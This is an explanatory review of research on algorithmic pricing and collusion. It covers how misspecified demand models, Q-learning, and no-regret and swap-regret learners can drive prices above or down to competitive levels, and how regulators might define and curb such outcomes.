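Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that maximises profit on that curve. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that when two sellers do this while ignoring each other, their prices can settle below, at or above the competitive price, depending on their early data. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) asked which outcome is likely when each firm first sets independent random prices for a period.

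Suppose that firm 1's true demand is q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂, that firm 2's is the mirror image, and that production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.667 and the monopoly price is 1. If firm 1 leaves p₂ out of its model, the slope that it estimates is, apart from random error,

−1 + 0.5 × Cov(p₁, p₂) / Var(p₁)

If the two prices have varied independently, their covariance is zero and the estimated slope is correct. If they have moved up and down together one for one, the estimated slope is −0.5. Firm 1 then underestimates customers' sensitivity to its price by half, and the most profitable price on its estimated demand curve, q = 1 − 0.5p, is 1, the monopoly price. When both firms charge 1, each earns 0.5. Either could earn 0.5625 by cutting its price to 0.75 while the other stayed at 1, but its model predicts that the cut would lower its profit.

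Prices can become correlated even if the early experiments were independent. If both firms start with low prices, both then raise them, so each firm's sales records come from a period when its rival was also raising prices. Baek and colleagues prove that final prices are above the competitive level whenever the firms' average starting prices are similar enough and on the same side of the competitive price. With two firms, this condition covers more than a quarter of all possible starting points. In the limiting case of identical average starting prices and very little early variation, prices rise to the monopoly level if the firms start below the competitive price.

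The paper also includes a simulation of the Boston rental market, which used demand estimates from earlier research and treated observed rents as the competitive benchmark. Simulated rents again ended above the benchmark for a broad range of starting conditions, and the effect appeared quickly. The objection about slow learning is therefore weak for this kind of software.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) is less pessimistic because its sellers never stop experimenting. An *oblivious* seller leaves rivals' prices out of its demand model, and an *informed* seller includes them. When oblivious sellers let their experiments fade too fast, prices can settle almost anywhere. In three runs with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one near neither. If oblivious sellers keep experimenting at full strength, prices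 converge to the competitive level, but the continuing random price changes reduce their revenue. An informed seller learns the true demand curve and earns more than its oblivious rivals. The only strict equilibrium is for every seller to be informed, and prices are then competitive. This result assumes that sellers maximise revenue one round at a time, so it doesn't show what informed sellers would do if they also considered future revenue.

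### Updating one price at a time

A Q-learning algorithm updates only its estimated value for the price it just charged. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that this can link two algorithms' estimates even if neither remembers past rounds.

In the two-price market, ignoring future profit, suppose both sellers value the low price at 0.30 and the high price at 0.25. Both charge the low price and earn 0.223, so the value they give it falls. The value of the high price stays at 0.25 because neither seller is trying it. Once the value of the low price falls below 0.25, both sellers switch to the high price at about the same time and earn 0.337, which raises its value. Later, a random experiment may lead one seller back to the low price, where it earns 0.368 for a while. The other now earns 0.118 at the high price, so it switches to the low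 price too. Both then earn 0.223, the low price loses value again, and the sellers return to the high price, a pattern that looks from outside like a price war followed by forgiveness.

In one of Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, about 70% of choices would have to be random to guarantee that both learners end up undercutting. Researchers normally use 10% or less. However, Baek and colleagues note that the link between the estimates also depends on slow learning and can disappear under different learning rates.

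Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the updating rule. Their *synchronous* learners revise the value of every price after each round, including prices they did not charge. After a round at the low price, such a seller records 0.223 for the low price and 0.118 for the high one. After a round in which both sellers charged the high price, it records 0.368 for the low price and 0.337 for the high one, so the low price has the higher value in both cases. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, synchronous updating drives prices to the competitive level when sellers care only about current profit. It requires full-information feedback, which many firms lack.

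### Punishment and error in a simulated stock market

The two accounts can both be true. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both punishment and shared error among Q-learning traders, under different market conditions. The traders in their study know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. Heavy trading pushes the price towards the asset's true value and uses up the profit, so the traders together earn more if they all trade cautiously. Other investors, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

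When there is little noise trading and prices track value only loosely, the algorithms learn to trade cautiously until the price strays far from its usual level, then punish each other by trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profit. The paper calls this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain such a scheme when there is a lot of noise trading or when prices track value closely. The algorithms still earn supracompetitive profits under these conditions, this time through "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trades have volatile payoffs. After a run of bad luck with a trade, an algorithm stops making it and never learns that the bad luck was temporary. After a run of good luck, it keeps making the trade, and later results gradually correct its estimate of the average payoff. Over time, the algorithms abandon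 aggressive trades much more often than cautious ones. Since all the algorithms make the same error, they end up trading cautiously.

Noise breaks up the accidental coordination of Hansen and colleagues' sellers, but it causes the error that Dou and colleagues' traders share. A regulator therefore could not tell from the amount of noise alone which markets are at risk. All the traders in these simulations run the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful for both kinds of collusion, though not strictly necessary.

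### Customers pay the same price

A $100 rent increase harms a tenant just as much if it results from a mistake by the landlord's software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who reject the punishment account, say that the harm to consumers remains. But the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last. Firms have a reason to correct a mistake that costs them money, as Exp3's advantage over Q-learning and the informed sellers' advantage over oblivious ones suggest.

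But firms may not notice the mistake. In the demand example above, each firm earns 0.5 at the monopoly price, against 0.444 at the competitive price, and its sales match its own forecast, so its accounts show no sign of a problem. Better software may not spread either. When Dou and colleagues let their algorithms choose how sophisticated to be, the algorithms could settle together on less advanced versions, even though any one could earn more by upgrading alone.

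Den Boer and colleagues' reassurance is therefore convincing for slow Q-learning, which few firms would have reason to adopt, but much less so for simple demand models, which firms already use and which can raise prices quickly.

### An experiment to separate strategy from mistake

The most direct test is to freeze one seller's learned strategy and search for the other seller's most profitable reply, including plans that cut the price for many rounds. If punishment holds prices up, the search should find nothing better than staying at the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this test on 1,024 pairs of sellers and found an average gain of 17.5%, which points to faulty learning. Both sellers were already playing their best reply in only one pair. The gain was still 10.4% in five further pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, though that is a small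 sample.

These figures seem to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that sellers forgo only 0.2% of their profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% covers only one departure from the usual price, after which the seller goes back to its old strategy. Their own search allows the seller to keep departing.

Testing against a frozen rival leaves out how a real rival might adapt. A fuller experiment would give one seller the better plan and then let the rival resume learning. If prices fell to the competitive level and stayed there, the original high prices depended on the sellers not having learned the better plan. If the rival learned to make the plan unprofitable and prices recovered, punishment could sustain high prices.

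Researchers could also vary patience and noise to tell punishment from error. In the trading simulations, profits that depend on punishment rise with patience and fall with noise, while those that depend on error rise with noise and hardly respond to patience. When patience varies, Calvano and colleagues' sellers mostly behave like sellers that punish. The same kind of seller may therefore punish brief price cuts effectively and still overlook longer cuts that would be profitable.

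## The view that good learning algorithms restore competition

A no-regret algorithm provably cannot keep missing a better fixed price, whereas a Q-learning seller can go on overlooking profitable price cuts. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) reviews this theory for economists and argues that such guarantees can help explain algorithms much as rationality helps explain human decision-makers. On this view, the high prices in the simulations come from particular kinds of algorithm, and prices become competitive when every seller's algorithm has a strong enough guarantee.

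The guarantee requires an algorithm to have low regret, which quite simple algorithms can achieve. It does not require the algorithm to find a Nash equilibrium. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can find one in every two-player game in a reasonable time.

### Multiplicative weights, round by round

The best-known no-regret algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods, production costs nothing, and total demand is 1. Each seller can charge 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80. The cheaper seller serves everyone, and if their prices are equal, they split the customers. The competitive price is 0.40, because dropping from a shared 0.80 to 0.60 raises a seller's profit from 0.40 to 0.60, and dropping from a shared 0.60 to 0.40 raises it from 0.30 to 0.40.

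The algorithm gives each price a weight of 1. In each round it picks a price at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then looks at the rival's price, works out what each of its own prices would have earned, and updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)^(profit / h)

The learning rate ε sets how fast the weights change, and h is the most a seller can earn in one round, which is 0.60 in this market. With ε = 1, a price's weight doubles after a round in which that price would have earned 0.60. The table shows three rounds, and each cell lists the figures for prices 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 in that order.

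| Round | Rival's price | Probability of each price | Profit each would have earned | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.59, 2.00, 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 31%, 39%, 31% | 0.40, 0.30, 0 | 2.52, 2.83, 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 36%, 41%, 23% | 0.20, 0, 0 | 3.17, 2.83, 1.59 |

The algorithm first becomes most likely to charge 0.60, which earned the most against a rival at 0.80. By the fourth round it is most likely to charge 0.40, with a probability of 42%. Its expected profit over the three rounds is 0.78. Charging 0.40 throughout would have earned 1.00, so its regret is 0.22, or about 0.07 a round.

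Over a longer run the regret shrinks. With k prices, n rounds and a suitably small learning rate, expected regret per round is at most

2h × √(ln k / n)

In this market, the bound is 0.013 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0013 after a million. It holds however the rival sets its prices.

The random choice is essential because an opponent who can predict an algorithm's choice can always make that choice the wrong one. Hartline proves that every algorithm without randomness therefore has some sequence of payoffs on which its regret never vanishes. UCB, the non-random algorithm that Hansen and colleagues' sellers used when they reached monopoly prices, guarantees vanishing regret only when the profit from each price follows a fixed distribution, and a rival that is also learning breaks that assumption.

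A seller with bandit feedback cannot fill in the profit column of the table, because it sees only the profit from the price it chose. Exp3, which den Boer and colleagues tested against Q-learning, is a form of multiplicative weights that uses estimated profits instead. Each round, it divides the profit it earned by the probability of choosing that price, and records zero for every other price. If it chooses a price a quarter of the time and earns 0.30 each time, it records 1.20 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.30.

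The estimates are right on average but very noisy, which slows learning. With 21 prices, the formulas in Hartline's review guarantee an expected regret below 1% of h after about 120,000 rounds with full information, and after about 4.4 million with bandit feedback. These are worst-case bounds, so actual learning can be faster.

### From low regret to equilibrium

When two no-regret algorithms play each other, the guarantee still restricts their joint behavior, even though neither faces a fixed opponent. Suppose both sellers' regret has fallen to zero, and there is a list of the price pairs they charged. A mediator picks a round from the list at random and privately tells each seller the price it charged in that round. If both sellers follow this advice, each earns on average what it earned in the past. If one seller instead commits to a fixed price before hearing the advice, while the other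 follows it, the first earns on average what that price would have earned in the past. Because its regret is zero, this is no more than it would earn by following the advice.

A pattern of joint play with this property is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. As the sellers' regret shrinks, the record of their play approaches the set of these equilibria. The set can be large, and the guarantee does not determine where in it the sellers will end up.

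In a *correlated equilibrium*, each seller hears the mediator's advice before deciding whether to follow it, and still cannot gain by departing from it. This condition is stricter because the advice may contain information about what the rival is about to do. It corresponds to zero *swap regret*, which means that the seller could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, or by making several such replacements at once. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the sellers choose independently of each other.

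The three-price market shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose both sellers charge 0.40 in half of the rounds and 0.80 in the other half, always matching each other. Each earns 0.20 in the low-price rounds and 0.40 in the high-price rounds, an average of 0.30. A fixed price of 0.40 or 0.60 would also have earned 0.30, and a fixed 0.80 would have earned 0.20, so neither seller has any regret. But if a seller had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.80, it would have earned 0.60 in those rounds instead of 0.40. Averaged over all rounds, its swap regret is therefore 0.10 a round. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, and customers pay 0.60 on average, although the competitive price is 0.40.

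### High prices without regret

With finer prices, the gap can be much larger. The two sellers still offer identical goods, with zero costs and a total demand of 1, but they can now charge any price up to a cap of 1. In every round, both charge the same random price. The probability that this price is at least x is 1/(ex) for any x from 1/e (about 0.37) up to the cap, where e is about 2.718. The price is therefore never below 1/e, and it is exactly 1 with probability 1/e.

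The average price is the area under this probability curve. It equals 1/e for the stretch from 0 to 1/e, where the probability is 1, plus

∫ 1/(ex) dx = (1/e) × [ln 1 − ln(1/e)] = 1/e

for the stretch from 1/e to 1. The total is 2/e, or about 0.74. Customers pay nearly three quarters of the monopoly price, and each seller earns half of that, about 0.37 a round.

A seller that switched to a fixed price x would serve every customer whenever the common price was above x, which happens with probability 1/(ex). Its average profit would be x × 1/(ex) = 1/e, the same 0.37. At a fixed price of 0.50 it would win the market 74% of the time, and at 0.80, 46% of the time. Fixed prices below 1/e earn less, and so does a fixed price of 1, which at best shares the market. Since no fixed price does better than the common random price, neither seller has any regret.

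Either seller would still undercut if it knew the current price. When both charge 0.60, each earns 0.30, and a cut to 0.59 would earn 0.59. So the pattern is not a correlated equilibrium, and an algorithm without swap regret could not stay in it. Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that coarse correlated equilibria with high prices exist in Bertrand games, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024).

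Two algorithms could produce such a common price without a real mediator if their prices happened to move together, as those of Hansen and colleagues' sellers did. The problem depends on the type of demand, however. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) searched by computer for the coarse correlated equilibria furthest from the competitive outcome in two small markets with nine prices each. When the cheapest seller took all the customers, the equilibria they found included high prices. In their example with differentiated goods and linear demand, every price in the equilibrium was close to the competitive one. Ordinary no-regret learning may therefore be enough of a safeguard in some markets where goods differ.

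### Learning without swap regret

Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret. The seller runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each price. The copy for 0.80 learns whether another price would have done better in the rounds in which the seller charged 0.80.

The seller then needs probabilities that fit all the copies' recommendations. Suppose there are two prices, and the low price's copy recommends the low price 70% of the time, while the high price's copy recommends it 40% of the time. The seller charges the low price with probability 4/7, because 4/7 × 0.7 + 3/7 × 0.4 = 4/7. Picking a price with these probabilities is then equivalent to picking a copy with the same probabilities and following its recommendation. The stricter guarantee takes longer to achieve. With 21 prices and full information, bringing swap regret below 1% of h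 takes up to 2.6 million rounds, about 21 times as long as for ordinary regret.

Hartline defines a seller's behaviour as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. The reasoning is that a seller's choices reveal what it knows. A seller that charges 0.60 in some rounds and 0.90 in others must have had some way to tell those rounds apart, and zero swap regret means it made full use of that information. The sellers at the common random price fail this test because each behaves as if it could tell high-price rounds from low-price ones, yet never uses that information to undercut.

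The definition also allows for prices that move together for innocent reasons. Two hotels with no arrangement between them may both raise their prices before a festival because each has noticed a rise in searches. Hartline shows that if sellers can have such private and possibly related information, the outcomes of ordinary competition are exactly the correlated equilibria, in a version that allows for uncertain demand.

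One could object that the definition is too strict, because a seller that posts a high price out of ignorance fails it, as do two patient sellers who hold the monopoly price in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Hartline accepts both consequences because such sellers are not competing, whether or not a lawyer would call it collusion.

### What the proofs cover

When firms sell identical goods, the strict guarantee is enough to bring prices down. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shows that in every correlated equilibrium, each firm earns at most one price step per customer in the market. With 1,000 customers, a unit cost of 0.10 and prices that rise in steps of 0.013 to a cap of 0.36, each firm would earn at most 13 a round, compared with 260 for a monopolist.

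The argument starts with the highest price that both sellers ever charge together. A seller at that price makes a sale only when its rival charges the same price, and then it gets half of the customers. One step lower, it would have had all of them. Charging the lower price instead would therefore have raised its profit, unless the top price was already within two steps of cost. A seller without swap regret cannot keep missing that gain, and the same argument then applies to the next price down. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that Hartline, Long and Zhang, and separately Chassang and Ortner, had already proved that two sellers without swap regret end up at competitive prices in more general markets.

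Simpler algorithms can reach the same outcome. An algorithm is *mean-based* if it almost never picks a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another price's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, although it guarantees only low ordinary regret.

The three-price market shows how two mean-based sellers arrive at 0.40. Whatever the rival charges, an even mix of 0.40 and 0.60 would have earned at least 0.10 a round more than 0.80. Over time, the total earnings from at least one of those two prices must therefore clearly exceed those from 0.80, and both sellers more or less stop charging 0.80. Against a rival that charges only 0.40 or 0.60, a price of 0.40 always earns more than 0.60, so the sellers move away from 0.60 as well. The pattern of alternating between 0.40 and 0.80 is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, but two mean-based sellers cannot stay in it.

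Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for two sellers of identical goods, provided the prices they can choose from are spaced closely enough. Their upper bound on the time this takes contains the factor k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78, so the theorem establishes where prices end up but gives no useful estimate of how long they take to get there.

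Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner extend the result to any number of sellers and to three demand models: one in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, linear demand, and the logit demand that Calvano and colleagues used. They show that mean-based sellers eventually choose only prices that survive the step-by-step elimination in the example. If the sellers are alike, at most two neighbouring prices survive, at or next to the competitive price. The proof allows for random shocks to profit and for firms that enter the market at different times. Calvano and colleagues simulated the same kind of market but found the opposite outcome because they used different algorithms.

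### Seven algorithms and ten million rounds

Since the proofs say so little about speed and cover only some algorithms, simulations have to fill the gap. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran a round robin of seven standard learners in the market with 1,000 customers and 21 prices. The learners were:

- Exp3, UCB and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's swap-regret method, all of which learn only from their own profits
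- PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that aims at cumulative profit
- three full-information learners, namely follow-the-regularised-leader (a relative of multiplicative weights), regret matching, and weighted fictitious play, which picks the best reply to the rival's recent prices

Each learner played every other and a copy of itself, which makes 28 markets. Every market ran ten times for ten million rounds.

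In 25 of the 28 markets, prices ended within two steps of cost. In the other three, on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the price cap), prices ended at 0.93 for UCB against itself, 0.46 for PPO against weighted fictitious play, and 0.25 for UCB against PPO. Exp3 and the swap-regret method ended at competitive prices against all seven opponents, although Exp3's ordinary no-regret guarantee does not by itself rule out high prices.

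The two UCB sellers charged about 0.343 and earned about 121 each. Either could have earned about 230 in a round by cutting its price by one step. As in Hansen and colleagues' simulations, UCB sellers cannot punish such a cut, so the price is high because neither seller discovers the gain from cutting it. PPO, by contrast, takes future profits into account, yet five of its seven markets became competitive, which suggests that looking ahead is not enough to produce high prices.

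Earlier simulations by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner also support this view for differentiated goods. They paired four common bandit algorithms in five markets, including some where firms had different costs. After 250,000 rounds, only pairs of UCB sellers had prices well above the competitive level. Even their results varied a lot from run to run, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. The tests used a faster variant of Exp3 that is not mean-based, because the variant the theorem covers explores for too long to be practical.

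One of the four, ε-greedy, usually picks the price that looks best but occasionally tries one at random. It is similar to the memoryless Q-learning that Banchio and Mantegazza found could settle at high prices, but it priced competitively in these markets, perhaps because of its learning rate or starting values.

Good learning algorithms can also take too long to restore competition. In the round robin, two full-information learners reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Markets with only bandit learners or PPO took between 100,000 and ten million, with a median of about 600,000. That median would take 68 years at one price change an hour, and almost six years at one every five minutes. Until then, bandit learners are still trying out many prices above cost, and customers pay those prices. Den Boer and colleagues argue that collusive profits would arrive too late to matter to a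 firm, and the same argument applies to the benefit of competitive prices for customers. The view is much more reassuring where sellers can see each other's prices and know demand well enough to learn from every price at once.

### Averages that settle while play does not

Many of the guarantees concern averages over all rounds, which can converge while the players' strategies keep changing. The standard illustration is *matching pennies*, a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a penny from Ben if the sides match and loses one to him if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

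Suppose instead that each player picks the best reply to what the other showed in the last round. If both start with heads, Ben switches to tails, then Anna does, then Ben switches back to heads, then Anna does, and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle, each player shows heads half of the time and all four combinations come up equally often, so the averages match the Nash equilibrium exactly. Both players have zero regret, because neither would have done better on average by always showing the same side. But anyone who knew the rule could predict every move.

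Hartline gives a similar example with a version of rock-paper-scissors, in which play cycles through six combinations and the average is a correlated equilibrium. Learning algorithms can also drift away from an equilibrium or behave chaotically, even in zero-sum games whose equilibria are easy to compute. A customer therefore can't predict the price on a given day from a low-regret guarantee alone.

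In the pricing games above, mean-based sellers avoid this problem. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that the probability that a seller chooses one of the surviving prices in the current round approaches 1, and with two neighbouring prices left, any cycling is small. Nothing similar limits cycling in markets where the equilibrium requires firms to randomise over a wide range of prices.

### Every seller has to comply

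A firm can meet Hartline's definition of competitive behaviour whatever its rivals do, but it cannot bring about competitive prices alone, because the theorems apply only when every seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret. Hartline therefore suggests that regulators require this property, which they could check from records of prices and sales.

Without such a rule, firms may have little reason to choose these algorithms. If one of the two UCB sellers in the round robin had used Exp3 from the start, the market would have ended at competitive prices, and that seller would have earned at most 26 a round in the long run instead of 121. Switching could still be profitable for a firm that cares mostly about the near future, since a better learner can undercut a slow rival for a long time before prices fall.

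One firm using an algorithm with no swap regret is not enough to restore competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a rival can keep prices high, and leave both firms better off, by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution without reacting to anything the first firm does.

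## The view that committing to an algorithm is enough to raise prices

A firm that lets an algorithm set its prices is committed to that algorithm's behaviour until someone replaces it, and a rival can plan around the commitment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that this alone can produce high prices, without the punishments that Calvano and colleagues describe or the learning errors that den Boer and colleagues blame.

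In the model, one seller, the *learner*, first installs a no-regret algorithm. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. The second seller may use any algorithm, but the most striking results concern a *static* seller, which draws its price from the same distribution in every round. A static seller cannot threaten the learner because it never reacts to what the learner does.

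### How random prices pull a learner upwards

Suppose again that the goods are identical, production costs nothing, total demand is 1 and no price can exceed 1. The cheaper seller serves everyone. The competitive price is then close to zero, and the monopoly profit is 1 a round.

If the static seller always charged a high price, such as 0.80, the learner would settle at 0.79 and take every customer. The static seller needs to make high prices profitable for the learner while still winning some sales itself, and it can do both by varying its price.

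Suppose its price exceeds x with probability 1/(ex), for every x from 1/e (about 0.37) up to the cap of 1, and equals the cap in the remaining 37% of rounds. The previous section's example of high prices without regret used the same distribution, but here only one seller draws from it. As in that example, any fixed price from 1/e to just under 1 earns the learner 1/e on average.

| Learner's price | Rounds the learner wins | Learner's profit | Static seller's profit |
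|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| just under 1 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The learner earns the same at all these prices, but the static seller earns far more when the learner's price is high. By charging 1 slightly more often, the static seller can make a price just under 1 the learner's single best choice. The static seller then sells nothing when it charges 1 and undercuts the learner in every other round. Its price has density 1/(ex²) below 1, so its average profit is the integral of x × 1/(ex²) from 1/e to 1, which is also 1/e. Customers again pay 2/e on average, or about 0.74.

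No other fixed distribution would earn the static seller more. Suppose the learner earns c from its best price. Then the probability that the static seller's price exceeds x is at most c/x, because otherwise the learner could earn more than c by charging x. This limits the static seller's profit to c × ln(1/c), which is 0.32 if c is 0.2 and 0.35 if c is 0.5. The limit is highest when c is 1/e, where it is also 1/e, or about 0.37.

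### Small proofs and large numerical effects

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues work with a list of k evenly spaced prices. Nobody has yet found a formula for the best distribution over such a list, but the researchers computed it for lists of up to 200 prices. Each seller earned about (k − 1)/(ek), or 0.364 with 100 prices, and customers paid about 0.73. The pattern has not been proved for every longer list.

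The paper's proofs cover a much wider range of behaviour but guarantee much smaller profits. In the first main result, the second seller can earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit against any no-regret learner, however finely spaced the prices are, by choosing every price with equal probability. The learner could earn at least 0.20 against such a rival by charging 0.50, so its best price cannot be below 0.20, and the random seller makes a sale whenever it charges less than that. By this argument, the random seller earns at least 6/625 a round, just under 0.01. The bound is very loose, because with finely spaced prices the learner's best reply is 0.50, which earns the learner 0.25 and the random seller 0.125, and customers pay 0.375 on average.

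The second result is that the learner shares in the gains. A second seller who earns c a round, by any strategy, must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 a round by always charging c/2, so a learner without regret must earn about that much or more. If c is 6/625, that is only about 0.00001 a round. The proofs therefore show that any second seller who does at least as well as random pricing keeps prices from falling to the competitive level. The claim that prices come close to the monopoly level, with both sellers profiting equally, rests on the numerical work.

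The model also favours high prices by assuming that total demand is fixed, so customers keep buying whatever the price. If customers are sensitive enough to price differences, the paper's results extend to a logit market, where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, but total demand is fixed there too.

### Why neither firm would switch algorithms

The third result requires a learner with no swap regret. Such a learner and a suitable static seller form a Nash equilibrium in algorithms, so neither firm could earn noticeably more per round in the long run by switching to any other algorithm.

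The learner's rival picks its prices with the same odds in every round and never responds to anything, so no algorithm can do better than the best fixed price, and the learner finds that price.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that the static seller cannot do better against the learner with a cleverer plan. Because the learner has no swap regret, in the rounds when it charged 0.90, that price was a best reply to the mix of prices its rival charged in those rounds. The rival could therefore have earned as much by committing to that mix from the start and letting the learner respond. The same holds for every other price the learner charged. The rival's average profit thus cannot exceed its *Stackelberg* payoff, the most a player can earn by committing first when the other best-responds.

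Learners with only ordinary no regret lack this protection. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller facing a buyer with a mean-based bidding algorithm could extract the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than a monopolist could earn with a fixed price. Hartline's review illustrates the weakness with a game like this one, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

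| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader can earn at most 0 by committing to a fixed mix of Up and Down. Suppose it plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000, against a learner that always picks the action with the best total so far. The learner plays Left in the first half and builds up 100. After 100 rounds of Down have wiped that out, the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn 1 a round, but its total is −900 because of the first half, so it needs 900 more rounds to catch up. The leader earns 2 a round during those 900 rounds, which averages 0.9 a round over the whole game.

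The learner ends with a total of zero, and no fixed action would have given it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 900 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A learner that minimises swap regret judges the rounds in which it plays Right separately, so it would soon notice this. (In some settings weaker algorithms are safe too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a proof that nobody can manipulate gradient-ascent bidders in repeated first-price auctions, although such bidders can have swap regret.)

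A firm that does not know its rival's aims has a reason of its own to choose an algorithm without swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible rival and clearly better against some. Every algorithm without swap regret is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights fails to be Pareto-optimal in some games. This criterion does not identify a single best choice, because infinitely many other algorithms also meet it, and in some contract games both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that its partner can manipulate.

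In the pricing game, protecting a learner against manipulation has the side effect of encouraging high prices, because its rival can then do no better than commit to the fixed distribution that keeps prices high. Each firm does best by choosing whichever of these two strategies its rival hasn't chosen. If both firms used learners, they would earn almost nothing, and either could raise its profit to about 0.37 by switching to the fixed distribution. If both drew independently from that distribution, each would earn 0.30, and either could raise its profit to about 0.37 by switching to a learner.

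### Is it collusion if only one firm misbehaves?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover outcomes like this one. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts the mathematics but rejects the label, because only the static seller behaves non-competitively.

Hartline argues that a learner that responds to a static rival with high prices is not colluding, because "collusion is a two-way thing," as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. Firms use pricing software because they do not know demand in advance, so a good algorithm must at least find the best price when the chance of a sale at each price stays the same from round to round. A static rival creates those conditions, and the learner's response is indistinguishable from that of any good algorithm.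 Hartline also argues that any sensible definition of collusion must leave each firm some way of not colluding. If the learner counted as a colluder here, a rival's conduct alone could make its owner guilty.

Hartline also denies that the static seller behaves reasonably. When the learner prices just under 1, a fixed price slightly below the learner's would have won every customer and earned nearly 1 a round. The static seller earns 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63 a round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can reply that the learner would have followed such a price down, so the static seller's restraint is profitable over the repeated game. Hartline thinks regulators must curb this kind of long-run optimisation, because competitive prices are by definition the equilibrium of the stage game.

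Both sides agree that prices are high, that customers lose, and that one well-behaved algorithm cannot prevent this. They also agree that a regulator would struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one. Hartline concludes that rules must cover both, and the proposed swap-regret requirement would rule out the static seller. Aaron Roth, one of the five researchers behind the original result, offered no remedy. He told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal.

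Whether this outcome counts as collusion matters most under laws that target collusion. If it does, the learner's owner may be implicated along with its rival, and if it doesn't, such laws may reach neither firm. A rule based on swap regret would avoid the question because it applies to each firm's conduct separately. Hartline argues persuasively that the learner's owner has done nothing wrong. It is harder to say whether the law should penalise a seller for setting random high prices that no one else agreed to, and the mathematical results don't settle it.

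### Algorithms that copy a rival's price

Earlier work on commitment assumed that algorithms could react. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) modelled firms that commit to algorithms in the short run but can discover each other's algorithms and later revise their own. Salcedo concluded that collusion is inevitable within certain parameter ranges.

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, give a simple version of the reasoning. They treat an algorithm as a rule that sets a firm's price based on its rival's current price. Suppose that in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, firm A's algorithm always charges the low price. Firm B loses nothing by installing an algorithm that copies A's price, because both firms will charge the low price for now anyway. When A next revises its algorithm, B's will soon match whatever A charges. A therefore starts at the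 high price, which earns more when both firms charge it. A also installs a copying algorithm of its own, so that B cannot profit from undercutting it later. Permanent low prices are therefore not an equilibrium, although they always are in an ordinary repeated game.

With two prices and standard demand, Lamba and Zhuk find that monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome. With many prices, neither firm earns less than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns about half the monopoly profit or more.

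These results depend on several strong assumptions. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a working-paper version of Calvano and colleagues' study, objects that the firms in Salcedo's model must be able to observe and decode a rival's algorithm while it stays unchanged. Lamba and Zhuk reply in effect that decoding is easy, since a firm can try each price briefly and see how the rival responds. That works for simple repricing rules but would be much harder against software whose response depends on a long history.

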